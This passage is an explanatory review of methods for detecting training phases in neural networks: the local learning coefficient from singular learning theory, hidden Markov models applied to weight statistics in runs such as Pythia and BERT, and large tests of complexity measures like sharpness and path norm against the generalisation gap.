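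Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with loss within the tolerance ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. Halving the tolerance halves the area, so λ = 1. Now suppose the loss is just w₁², so the second weight makes no difference. The low-loss settings form a strip of width 2√ε, whose area shrinks only by a factor of √2 when the tolerance halves, so λ = 1/2. Cutting the tolerance to a hundredth of its value removes 99% of the disc's area but only 90% of the strip's.

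In sums like these, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient and an unused direction adds nothing. A direction in which the loss grows as w⁴ adds 1/4, because the loss is flat near the bottom but still rises further out. A low coefficient means many ways to change the weights without harming the loss, so the coefficient also works as a measure of complexity. It doesn't measure curvature. The bowl 100w₁² + 100w₂² is much steeper than the first one, but its area also halves when the tolerance halves, so λ is still 1.

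The theory links the coefficient to stages of learning through a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns probability to every setting of the weights according to how well it fits *n* examples. A region with loss L and coefficient λ has a free energy of about nL + λ log n, and nearly all the probability is in the region where this is lowest. With few examples, that can be a simpler region, with a lower λ, despite its higher loss. The probability shifts to a region whose loss is lower by ΔL and whose coefficient is higher by Δλ once n/log n exceeds Δλ/ΔL. If ΔL is 0.01 and Δλ is 10, this happens at about 9,100 examples.

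Singular learning theory predicts that Bayesian learning proceeds in jumps that lower the loss and raise the local learning coefficient. But ordinary training follows gradients from a single starting point, and nobody has established how closely it resembles Bayesian learning. The theory also gives no alarm threshold comparable to 2/η, the limit on curvature in gradient descent.

### How the estimator works

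No one can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. The usual estimator, which Edmund Lau and colleagues devised, pushes the weights around with noise and measures how much the loss rises:

1. Start from a checkpoint w* and record its loss.
2. Draw a batch of examples and change the weights by −(s/2) × [nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)], plus Gaussian noise with variance *s*. The gradient term pulls the weights towards low loss, and the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint.
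3. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, in several independent chains, recording the loss at each step.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average recorded loss, and multiply by nβ.

This works because the sampler spends time at each level of excess loss *e* in proportion to e^(λ−1) × exp(−nβe). The first factor is the volume available at that level, and the second is the weighting toward low loss. The average of *e* under this distribution is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ.

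Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator throughout the training of two small transformers. For the larger, a language model, each reading used 20 chains of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradient calculations, with γ = 100 and nβ = 21.7. If each calculation takes as much computation as a training step, 12 or 13 readings use as much as the entire 50,000-step run. A weight norm needs no gradients. The readings for this one model took about 200 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Using fewer chains on a different type of chip reduced the time to about two hours per run, so 200 hours is far from the minimum.

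The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings. If the steps are too large, it diverges, and if they are too small, it never converges. If γ is too weak, the sampler can move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, which produces a negative estimate. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings with a grid search on final checkpoints, then tried them on some earlier ones because settings that work late in training can fail early on. A developer watching a new run has no final checkpoint to tune on and would have to take the settings from an earlier run.

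The coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates when γ was large enough, but they regard the reason as an open problem.

### Stages in two small transformers

The language model had about 3 million weights and two layers of attention heads. The other model had about 50,000 weights and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contained pairs (x, y) generated by a new hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next *y*.

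Hoogland and colleagues divided each run into stages by fitting a smooth curve to the estimates and computing its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or close to zero. A stage is therefore a period in which the coefficient mostly rises or mostly falls, levelling off briefly at each end. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure that matched each stage.

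In the table, LM is the language model and LR is the regression model. The last column is the fall in the loss multiplied by nβ, which was 21.7 for LM and 66.7 for LR.

| Stage | Steps | Main changes | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | Fall in loss × nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one | −2.33 | +26.4 | 50.6 |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 | 26.5 |
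| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop | −0.18 | −1.6 | 3.9 |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves | −0.40 | +8.6 | 8.7 |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | None found | −0.34 | +1.8 | 7.4 |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts about zero, whatever the examples | −0.32 | +21.4 | 21.3 |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns from the examples in its input | −2.21 | +149 | 147 |
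| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalisation layer fall to zero | −0.07 | −12.3 | 4.7 |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same changes continue, and the collapse spreads to earlier layers | −0.05 | −44.1 | 3.3 |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None found | −0.03 | +3.6 | 1.9 |

Separate tests support these matches. For example, setting the position information to zero barely changed the language model's loss during LM1 but increased it from LM2 onwards. In the regression model, the boundaries at the start and end of LR2 are clearly visible in the loss, but the two later boundaries, and all those of the language model, are much harder to see in the loss.

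Hoogland and colleagues repeated the stage division on five seeds for each model. The first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run, although LM5 split further in three of the language-model runs. This is good evidence that the curve's shape is reproducible, but the detailed matches come from one run of each model.

The last column of the table shows how much information the coefficient provides beyond the loss. The estimate is nβ times the gap between the average loss of the sampled weights and the loss of the checkpoint. If the checkpoint's loss falls while the average loss of the sampled weights stays the same, the estimate must rise by nβ times the fall. The actual rise in LR1, LR2 and LM4 is almost exactly that amount, so its size provides little information beyond the loss. The coefficient is most informative in LM3, LR3 and LR4, where it fell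 even though the loss was also falling.

The theory is weakest at explaining the stages in which the coefficient falls. Its standard example is a jump to a more complex solution with a lower loss. The theory also allows the coefficient to fall, because a simpler solution with the same loss would have a lower free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full account of these stages is still missing. In the regression model, many other weights stop affecting the output once the normalisation weights vanish, which probably explains part of the fall. For LM3, Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interaction between heads may be involved.

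The local learning coefficient defined the four boundaries between training stages in the regression model. Two measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, revealed only one of them. Because the coefficient defined the boundaries, this result shows that curvature contains different information, but not that it is a worse detector. A later study compares the coefficient with 53 measures.

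### Coefficients for single attention heads

A coefficient for the whole model can show that something is changing but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) measured the coefficient for a single attention head by adding noise to its weights while holding the rest of the model's weights fixed. The definition is the same, except that V(ε) counts only the settings of that head's weights.

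In the same kind of two-layer language model, the coefficient curves for different attention heads looked similar at first and then separated. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their functions, such as attending to the previous token or completing repeated patterns. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many token sequences had higher coefficients than induction heads, which follow a simple rule.

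The researchers can also compute the coefficient on a different kind of text from the training text. The two induction heads ended training with nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on computer code, which suggested that it had specialised in patterns common in code. When the team disabled each head in turn, that head mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters. This result is more useful for monitoring than another match with a known stage, because a separate experiment supported a hypothesis drawn from the coefficient.

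No one knows the true coefficient of a head in a trained transformer, so the study treats the order of the estimates as more reliable than their values. The clustering also used curves from all of training, so it doesn't show how early an observer could have told the heads apart.

### Steps that the weight norm does not show

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its formula replaces the loss with regret, the gap between the average reward and the best achievable one. It predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

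They tested this with an agent, a "mouse", that searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Most runs passed through three phases. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner but passed through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

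Across 25 seeds, the estimated coefficient averaged about 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, rising rapidly between phases. The weight norm rose steadily from about 70 to 77 in the same runs, so the theory-derived measure showed transitions that this generic statistic missed.

But the regret dropped at the same transitions, and anyone training an agent already records its rewards. Elliott and colleagues also identified the phases from the agent's behaviour rather than from the coefficient. To check whether the coefficient simply mirrors the regret, they tested whether the two are linearly related. In the 23 runs that visited all three phases, the relationship was not linear (p ≈ 0.0001). The coefficient could still carry the same information as the regret if the relationship is curved.

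Elliott and colleagues found better evidence by recalculating the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. The second and third policies are both perfect in those episodes, so regret can't distinguish them. The coefficient still often spiked or changed slope when the agent moved from one to the other. These estimates varied much more within and between runs than the original ones, and the researchers didn't report a false alarm rate for them.

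The main estimates also fell gradually during the third phase in every run, while the policy hardly changed. The team interprets this as the network finding a simpler way to represent the same policy. An alarm set to detect any marked change in the coefficient could therefore go off when behaviour has hardly changed.

Each reading took five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes. For comparison, the team fitted a formula for how long the agent takes to leave the first phase. The formula uses no internal signal. Its only inputs are two settings chosen before training, the share of random cheese positions and the strength of the preference for early rewards. Its error was at most 9.1%, but the team fitted and scored it on the same runs, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

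Their advice on settings is also relevant to the language and regression models. They warn that if the noise is too strong relative to the gradient and the pull towards the checkpoint, the sampler spends most of its time at policies no better than a generic one, so the estimate mainly reflects how good the checkpoint is. They expect this problem to be smaller in supervised learning, but it would make the rise in the coefficient nearly equal to the scaled fall in the loss, as seen in LR1 and LR2.

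### Detecting a stage and predicting one

None of these studies predicted a transition before it occurred. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the coefficient as largely retrospective and note that no one has yet used it to make such a prediction.

The method of drawing boundaries would need changes before a live monitor could use it. The smooth curve uses checkpoints from both sides of a boundary, and a pause can be recognised only after the coefficient starts moving again. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, whether to use steps or their logarithm, and how close to zero the slope must be. Once these are fixed, a program can find the stages without further judgement. But no one committed to these choices before seeing any curves, so the curves may have influenced them. The estimator's settings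 are also a concern.

The matching is also less strict than it appears in the table. The five stages cover the whole run, so any change in the model must fall inside one of them. A stronger test would measure how close the changes are to the stage boundaries and compare that with randomly placed boundaries. It would also need a rule for stages such as LM5 and LR5, which had no matching change. Without a list of expected events, we can't tell whether these stages are false alarms or the team didn't look for the right change.

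The studies also don't include negative runs, such as language models that never form induction heads. One-layer models would be a natural choice. Hoogland and colleagues computed the coefficient for one, but not to count false alarms. All three studies come from overlapping teams connected with Timaeus, a research organisation that works on this theory, so replication by others would be valuable.

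### The objection from gradual learning

A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong post *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* argued that the language-model results need no special theory. Some abilities depend on several components, each useful only once the others exist. Progress starts slowly, speeds up as the components begin to support each other, and levels off when the ability is complete. This produces an S-shaped curve even though each component develops gradually.

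The effect appears in a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, whose output is the product *ab*. The target is 1 and the loss is (1 − *ab*)². The gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*, and the gradient for *b* is proportional to *a*, so both weights change slowly while they are small. If both start at 0.01 and are trained by gradient descent with very small steps, the product takes about 60% longer to reach 0.1 than it takes to go from 0.1 to 0.9.

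On this account, the language model can't learn common three-token sequences until it uses token positions, and it can't complete repeated patterns until it has a previous-token head. The stages follow from the order in which these components become available. The commenter also doubted that the method would help with the behaviours that matter most for safety. A model may learn those behaviours through many small transitions across a large share of its weights, and any overall measure would blur these transitions together.

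Some evidence supports this view. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sharp change in the model. They also describe an experiment by Olsson and colleagues that built the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention calculation. In-context learning then improved earlier in models with more than one layer, as one would expect if the lack of that component had been delaying it. The stage in which induction heads formed, LM4, was also long, lasting 8,500 steps, or 17% of the run.

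The proponents answer the objection only indirectly. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be fairly gradual, with brief pauses between them, and expect only large changes to appear in the coefficient for the whole model. Daniel Murfet, who had the idea of using the coefficient to divide training into stages, distinguishes two meanings of "phase transition" in an explanation that appears in *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. One is the Bayesian jump between regions as the number of examples grows. The other is an S-shaped loss curve during ordinary training, for which he knows of no agreed formal definition. Both sides therefore accept that the curves are S-shaped but disagree about whether the Bayesian theory explains them.

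Unlike a measure derived from a known mechanism, the local learning coefficient can point to a period worth investigating in a network that no one understands yet. This is its proponents' main practical argument, and it doesn't depend on who is right in this dispute. The objection is a bigger problem for the claim that the stages confirm the theory, because gradual learning of dependent components predicts most of the same stages.

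For a transition with a known mechanism, tracking the mechanism's components may also give an earlier warning. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to pass information to each other during LM2, before the boundary at step 6,500 and before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Hoogland and colleagues found this by measuring how strongly the heads' weights connect, which requires no sampling. They identified the relevant heads from the finished circuit, so a live monitor would have to track every pair of heads and allow for the extra false alarms.

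## Fifty-three measures compared as detectors of training phases

Researchers who used the local learning coefficient to find training stages had to choose a rule for where each stage ends. A hidden Markov model (HMM) can find those boundaries from any signal, or from many signals at once. Researchers first used HMMs to combine generic statistics, and later used them as a common detector to compare 53 measures.

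### How a hidden Markov model divides a run

An HMM treats a training run as a sequence of hidden states, with one state per checkpoint and fixed probabilities of staying in a state or moving to another. In a Gaussian HMM, the readings in each state follow a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and covariance (how much the signals vary, separately and together). The Baum-Welch algorithm fits the means, covariances and probabilities to recorded runs. It starts from a guess, estimates how likely each checkpoint is to belong to each state, uses those estimates to recalculate the values, and repeats until the values barely change. Because the result is sensitive to scale, the analyst first standardises each signal by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

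Suppose an HMM has two states, A and B, and two standardised signals, x and y. In state A, x averages 0.8 and y averages −0.8. In state B, the averages are swapped. Within a state, each signal varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.6. At each checkpoint, a run in A has a 5% chance of moving to B, and it never returns. A single reading of x and y multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^(4.44(x − y)).

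Suppose a run is in A and the next reading is (0.1, 0.3), which favours B by 2.4 to 1. A method that ignores the order of checkpoints, such as k-means clustering, would assign the reading to B. The HMM also accounts for the 19 to 1 odds that a run in A stays there, so it gives A a probability of 89%. If the following reading is (−0.5, 0.6), which favours B by 133 to 1, the probability that the run is now in B rises to 96%. The probability that it was already in B at the previous checkpoint also rises, to 69%. The usual way of labelling a finished run uses these later readings, so it can date a change earlier than a live observer could have detected it.

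The analyst also has to choose the number of states. More states always fit the data at least as well, so the usual choice minimises the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L

where *p* is the number of fitted quantities, *n* is the number of readings and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. With 14 signals, each state has 14 means and 105 variances and covariances, so the penalty for an extra state is large.

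BIC doesn't test whether training really has separate phases. Suppose a signal rises in a straight line over 100 checkpoints. If one state fitted to the whole line has a standard deviation of 1, two states fitted to half each have standard deviations of 0.5. Adding the second state raises ln L by about 64, while the added penalty is equivalent to a drop of only about 12, so two states get the better BIC even though the signal never changed abruptly.

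### Fourteen weight statistics and forty seeds

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* to study why runs that differ only in their seed can learn at very different speeds. They computed 14 generic statistics from the weights at each checkpoint. Nine describe the distribution of the weights and biases, including their norms, means and variances. The other five describe what each layer can do to its input, such as the most it can stretch a vector. For each task, they trained models with 40 seeds and held out 20% of the runs to choose the number of states by BIC.

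On addition modulo 113, the best model by BIC had six states. Every run started in state 1, where it memorised the training examples, and reached a low loss in state 3. The fastest of three featured runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, while slower runs passed through state 2, or through states 5 and 2. The most influential statistic was the L2 norm, which measures the weights' overall size. Compared with state 1, it was 1.68 standard deviations lower in state 3, 0.59 lower in state 2 and 2.08 lower in state 5. Hu and colleagues conclude that networks generalise fastest after a "just-right" drop in the norm.

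All 40 runs had the same weight decay, so that setting can't explain the differences between them, as it might in other studies where the weight norm identified the runs that grokked. But the loss is already low in state 3, so the 1.68 drop may reflect the norm of a model that has already generalised, rather than being an early sign that it will. The slower runs eventually reached the same state.

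The L2 norm was also important in sparse parities, where a small network must learn which three of 40 input bits determine the answer. The norm fell early in the fast runs, while the slow runs first entered a state with a higher norm. In both tasks, the choice of the L2 norm depends on the formula for influence, which measures how much a small change in a statistic would alter the probability of a state. Hu and colleagues replaced the formula used in an earlier version of the paper after a reader found a significant error.

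By contrast, all 40 runs of ResNet18, a standard image classification network, followed the same path through five states on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 norm both rose at every transition. Since an HMM will divide even a straight line into states, these five may be sections of a gradual change rather than separate phases.

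The team then changed the training setup to test whether the task itself causes paths to fork. When they removed ResNet18's batch normalisation and residual connections, which stabilise it, its path forked. In 29 of the 40 runs, the network entered a state associated with fast learning, and these runs took about 3,530 steps on average to reach the target accuracy. In 12 runs, including at least one that visited both states, it entered a slow state, and these took about 7,260 steps on average. In the opposite experiment, adding layer normalisation and using smaller batches made modular addition converge about 30 times faster and removed the forks. This is good evidence that forks reflect unstable training, whatever the task.

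### Detour states and the regression on finished runs

To connect states with learning speed, Hu and colleagues calculated the share of checkpoints that each run spent in each state. They used linear regression to relate those shares to convergence time, the step at which validation accuracy first passed a threshold. They call a state a "detour" if some runs converge without visiting it and more time spent there is associated with slower convergence. States 2 and 5 were detours in modular addition.

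| Task | States chosen | Forked paths | Variance in convergence time explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 6 | Yes | 98% |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | No | 51% |
| Sparse parities | 6 | Yes | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | No | 9% |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Yes | 91% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | No | 5% |

These percentages are based on the share of time each run spends in each state, counted over the whole run, including the steps after the model converged. They therefore don't measure forecasting accuracy, and Hu and colleagues explicitly say they are not forecasting convergence. Suppose every run lasts 20,000 steps and its last state begins exactly when the model generalises. A run that generalises at step 8,000 spends 60% of its time in the last state, and one that generalises at step 12,000 spends 40%. The share determines the convergence time exactly, but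 it can't be calculated until the run is over. A high percentage does show that state boundaries found from the weights alone can match changes in accuracy, which is useful for explaining a run afterwards.

Standardising the signals also uses data from later in training. Hu and colleagues calculated each run's mean and standard deviation from up to its first 1,000 checkpoints, whereas someone monitoring a run at checkpoint 50 would have to use values from earlier runs.

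The study also doesn't settle whether 14 statistics are better than one. An HMM fitted to the L2 norm alone used between 5 and 15 states across the six setups, compared with 3 to 6 for the full set. Hu and colleagues prefer the smaller number because each state is easier to interpret. But BIC penalises an extra state much more heavily when there are 14 signals, which may partly explain why the full model has fewer. Comparing how well the two versions identify slow runs would be more informative.

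### The same method in language model pretraining

Hu and colleagues also applied the method to five training runs of BERT, an early language model. The average weight followed one path in two runs and a different path in the other three, although the loss fell at about the same rate in all five. The researchers suggest that the two groups of models might behave differently on new kinds of data, but they didn't test this.

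Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used more runs. They trained Pythia, a family of small open language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, and fitted a five-state HMM to the weight statistics at each size. In 48 of the 50 runs, the model passed through the states in order without going back. The other two runs, both at the largest size, took different paths through the states and had loss spikes and sudden drops in test scores. Long before their scores fell, they had entered one state too early and failed to reach the next. They then moved into a state where the singular values, which measure how much a layer stretches its input in different directions, varied more. When that variation collapsed, performance dropped sharply.

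A fork therefore identified both failed runs and no others, but the HMM had learned its states from the same runs. Detecting the early deviation during training could also be difficult, because even the eight normal runs at that size entered the state in question at widely varying steps, with a mean of 35,000 and a standard deviation of 24,100. An alarm for early entry would need a threshold that separates the failed runs from this normal variation.

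Van der Wal and colleagues tested whether the time spent in each state could predict the final test scores. For the largest models, it explained 99% of the variance, mainly because two runs were far worse than the other eight. For the smaller sizes, it explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3%, an average of 46%. With ten runs and five shares of time that must add up to the whole run, random numbers would explain about 44% on average, so the results for the smaller models give little sign of a real relationship. Even for the largest models, a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 84% of the run.

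States did transfer between model sizes. The researchers labeled the largest models using HMMs fitted to smaller ones. With HMMs from models with 31, 70 or 160 million weights, the resulting shares explained at least 96% of the variance in final scores, but with the HMM from the smallest models they explained only 18%. Transfer is useful because few developers can train a very large model ten times to fit an HMM. But the regression used the largest models' own final scores, so it didn't test whether the states can forecast a new model's score.

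In the most recent of these studies, *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text in four different orders. One was random, and the others sorted the text by how early people learn its words, how common the words are, or how varied its verbs are. They fitted one five-state HMM jointly to the runs with 14 million weights, using the same number of weight statistics as Hu and colleagues. The models passed through the same states in all four orders, but spent different amounts of time in each. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that the order of the data doesn't create new broad phases, at least in a five-state model.

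Other signals in the same study did differ. Late in training, models with up to 160 million weights that saw the text in random order developed a sharp imbalance in their output layer, with a few directions dominating the rest, while the models trained on sorted text did not. The shared map of states does not show this difference, perhaps because the HMM's statistics summarise many weight matrices together and so dilute a change in a single layer.

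### Comparing 53 measures with one detector

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, from ICML 2026, uses HMMs to compare signals instead of combining them. According to the paper, the most reliable existing methods for detecting training phases depend on knowing how the model does the task. The paper tests 53 measures that don't require this knowledge, each a single number computed from the model's weights, internal representations or outputs.

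Earlier studies had mostly tested such measures separately, often on different models and with different alarm rules. Here, each measure is judged by how well Gaussian HMMs fitted to its trajectory recover the training phases. The tests use modular addition and a new multilingual version, in which the share of data in each language controls how closely one transition follows another. Three measures are most consistently among the best:

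- Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. If the model gives answer *c* the probability p_c, the entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c. With 113 possible answers, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 4.73 when all answers are equally likely. The calculation doesn't need the correct answer, so the entropy also falls if a model becomes confidently wrong.
- PCA effective dimension measures how many directions a set of vectors, such as the model's activations, really uses. Principal component analysis (PCA) gives the variance λ_k along each direction, which is also the basis of spectral entropy. One common formula is (Σλ_k)² / Σλ_k². Four equally important directions give a dimension of 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the variance and the others for 1% each, the result is about 1.06.
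- The local learning coefficient is the complexity measure based on the volume of low-loss weight settings. Its proponents also describe it as a kind of effective dimension, as in the LessWrong post *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models*, but it concerns changes to the weights, so it isn't interchangeable with the PCA measure.

Of the three measures, only the local learning coefficient is derived from a theory of learning. The result supports using it as a general detector but doesn't show that it clearly outperforms the other two. The comparison deliberately tests only measures that don't depend on the task, so it can't show whether any of the three would beat a mechanism-derived measure, such as restricted loss in modular addition.

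With 53 candidates, some will do well by chance. Even if the rankings in the two settings were unrelated, about two measures would, on average, be in the top ten of both. Doing well in both settings is therefore only modest evidence that a measure is generally good, especially since both settings involve modular addition. A good next test would be to apply these three measures to a different task, with no further selection.

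Recovering phases is also a different task from raising an alarm, because an HMM assigns every checkpoint to a state even in runs where the event of interest never happens. In the grokking experiments of Truong and colleagues, spectral entropy fell even in simple networks that never generalised, and an HMM would probably divide that fall into states. Anyone who wants to use one of these measures as an alarm would still need to test it on runs where the event doesn't happen.

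### Why overlapping transitions defeat the detector

When transitions overlap, recovery gets worse for all 53 measures, and also when the HMM is fitted directly to validation accuracy, which measures progress on the task itself. According to the paper, this suggests that its HMM-based framework has limitations.

Suppose, for example, that accuracy in each of two languages rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% over ten checkpoints. If the second language starts 30 checkpoints after the first, the average accuracy stays at 50% for 20 checkpoints, and a Gaussian HMM can easily identify that plateau as a state. If the second language starts only five checkpoints after the first, the average is 25% at checkpoint 5, 75% at checkpoint 10 and 100% at checkpoint 15. It never levels off partway, so no constant mean describes the period between the two transitions. Tracking the two accuracies separately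 doesn't solve the problem, because the second language is already half learned when the first is complete.

Average accuracy rises by 5 percentage points per checkpoint, then by 10 while both languages are improving, then by 5 again. A detector of slope changes could therefore find when the second transition began and when the first one ended. The Gaussian HMM misses both points because it models each state as having a constant average, even though the signal is perfectly accurate.

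A score under overlap depends on both the measure and the HMM, so a poor score doesn't show that the measure is uninformative. The scoring may favour measures that move in steps over measures that change steadily but contain the same information. The ranking is more trustworthy when transitions are well separated, but overlap is more realistic. The paper notes that it arises naturally when models acquire abilities in close succession.

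One possible improvement is an autoregressive HMM, in which each reading depends on previous readings as well as the current state. A state can then represent a steady rise instead of a fixed level. Hu and colleagues suggested trying this model in 2023. If such a detector recovered the phases well from validation accuracy, a low score for another measure would more likely reflect the measure than the detector. Another option is to monitor groups of examples separately, so that two abilities learned at the same time don't merge into one curve.

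### What the leading measures cost

Prediction entropy requires only a forward pass on a fixed set of examples, and no extra work if the developer already runs those examples to measure the loss. The same pass provides the activations for PCA. PCA itself takes little computation for a model like the modular-addition transformer of Hu and colleagues, whose activation vectors have 128 entries. The computation grows quickly with vector length, but approximate methods can find the main directions with much less of it.

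The local learning coefficient takes far more computation, with each reading requiring 4,000 gradient calculations in the language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a full gradient calculation, so with batches of the same size, one reading of the coefficient takes about 12,000 times as much computation as one reading of the entropy. Computing the coefficient at every checkpoint would be justified only if it detected changes that the other two measures miss. A developer could instead record entropy and effective dimension throughout the run, and compute the coefficient only for saved checkpoints around a suspected transition.

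## Complexity measures from theory tested across thousands of networks

The comparison of 53 measures tracked each one through training, but only on modular addition. The largest tests of theory-derived measures cover thousands of image classifiers, each measured once, after training. These tests check how well the measures predict the generalisation gap, which is a network's error rate on unseen examples minus its error rate on the training examples. A complexity measure is a number, computed without unseen examples, that should be higher when this gap is larger.

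These tests don't involve transitions, so they give no lead times or false alarm rates. A measure could rank finished networks well and still not change when a single network does during training. The tests are useful for monitoring because they give evidence on whether a measure keeps its meaning when the learning rate, depth or dataset changes. Anyone who sets a threshold based on earlier runs assumes that it does.

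### Three measures and their formulas

Many complexity measures come from generalisation bounds, which are theorems that typically have the form

test error ≤ training error + √(μ/m)

where *m* is the number of training examples and μ is the measure. For modern networks, μ is usually so large that the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The measure may still rank networks correctly, and the large tests check this.

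The path norm is a norm-based measure. To compute it, square every weight, feed the network an input made up entirely of ones, and add up the outputs:

path norm = Σ_i f_{w²}(1)[i]

Here f_{w²} is the network with each weight squared, and *i* runs over its outputs. For a chain of two weights, 2 and 3, the path norm is 2² × 3² = 36. Doubling the first weight and halving the second changes neither the chain's output nor the path norm, which is still 4² × 1.5² = 36, but it raises the sum of squared weights from 13 to 18.25.

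The inverse margin is 1/γ², where γ is the 10th percentile of the margins on the training set. An example's margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A large γ means that the network scores the correct class well above every other class on most training examples. But doubling the weights of the last layer also doubles γ, without changing any prediction.

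The PAC-Bayes measure comes from a theory that bounds the average error of noisy copies of a network:

‖w‖²/(4σ²) + log(m/δ) + 10

In this formula, *w* is the list of all weights and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. σ is the largest standard deviation of random noise on the weights that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. Networks in flat regions of the loss tolerate more noise, which lowers the measure. Sharpness measures replace the random noise with the most harmful weight change of a limited size. A magnitude-aware version lets each weight change in proportion to its size. All of these take far more computation than a norm, because finding σ requires testing noisy copies of the network at successive noise levels.

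### More than 40 measures on 10,000 networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 complexity measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with each of the 2,187 combinations. The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes. Including repeats and a second dataset, SVHN, which has images of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

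Each network was trained until its loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of steps instead, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalization gap.

The score is based on Kendall's τ, which here equals the share of pairs of networks that a measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. The team calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. This prevents a single influential setting from dominating the score. A measure that reflected only depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would score 0.36 on all pairs pooled but only 0.11 on this average.

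| Measure | Average correlation | Range across the seven settings |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (based on how far each layer can stretch its input) | −0.43 | −0.91 to −0.07 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.34 | −0.83 to 0.53 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 0.1 | −0.28 | −0.86 to 0.44 |
| Gradient noise after one epoch | 0.10 | −0.52 to 0.38 |
| Gradient noise at the end | 0.29 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
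| Path norm | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.93 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.71 |
| Sharpness | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.82 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.82 |
| True gap plus random error of 2 percentage points | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.72 |

The spectral bound failed most clearly. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was negative for every setting, so networks with a higher bound tended to generalise better. Magnitude-aware sharpness did best, ranking about 76% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the true gap did when a small random error was added to it. The inverse margin was only weakly related to the gap. Its average correlation is 0.12 in the paper's main results but −0.12 in the appendix, so the direction of the relationship is unclear. The path norm's correlation for dropout also differs, at 0.27 in the main results and −0.19 in the appendix.

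Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.52 on SVHN too. But its score fell to 0.26, below the path norm's 0.35, when the team stopped training on CIFAR-10 at a loss of 0.1. The best measure therefore depended on how far training had gone, which is a problem for monitoring a single measure throughout a run. The table also includes two measures available early in training, the gradient noise after one epoch and the number of steps to reach a loss of 0.1. Both had weak average correlations that changed sign between settings.

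The results also depend on details of the formulas. One norm-based measure, the product of the *d* layers' sums of squared weights, had an average correlation of 0.12. Taking the *d*th root of that product and multiplying by *d* raised the average to 0.38, close to the scores of the PAC-Bayes and sharpness measures. The two formulas rank networks of equal depth identically, so the whole improvement came from comparisons across depths, where the correlation rose from −0.91 to 0.91. The second formula is defensible because it stops the measure from growing automatically with depth. But a researcher who chose between the formulas after seeing the results could make norms look either useless or competitive.

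### How an average can hide a reversal

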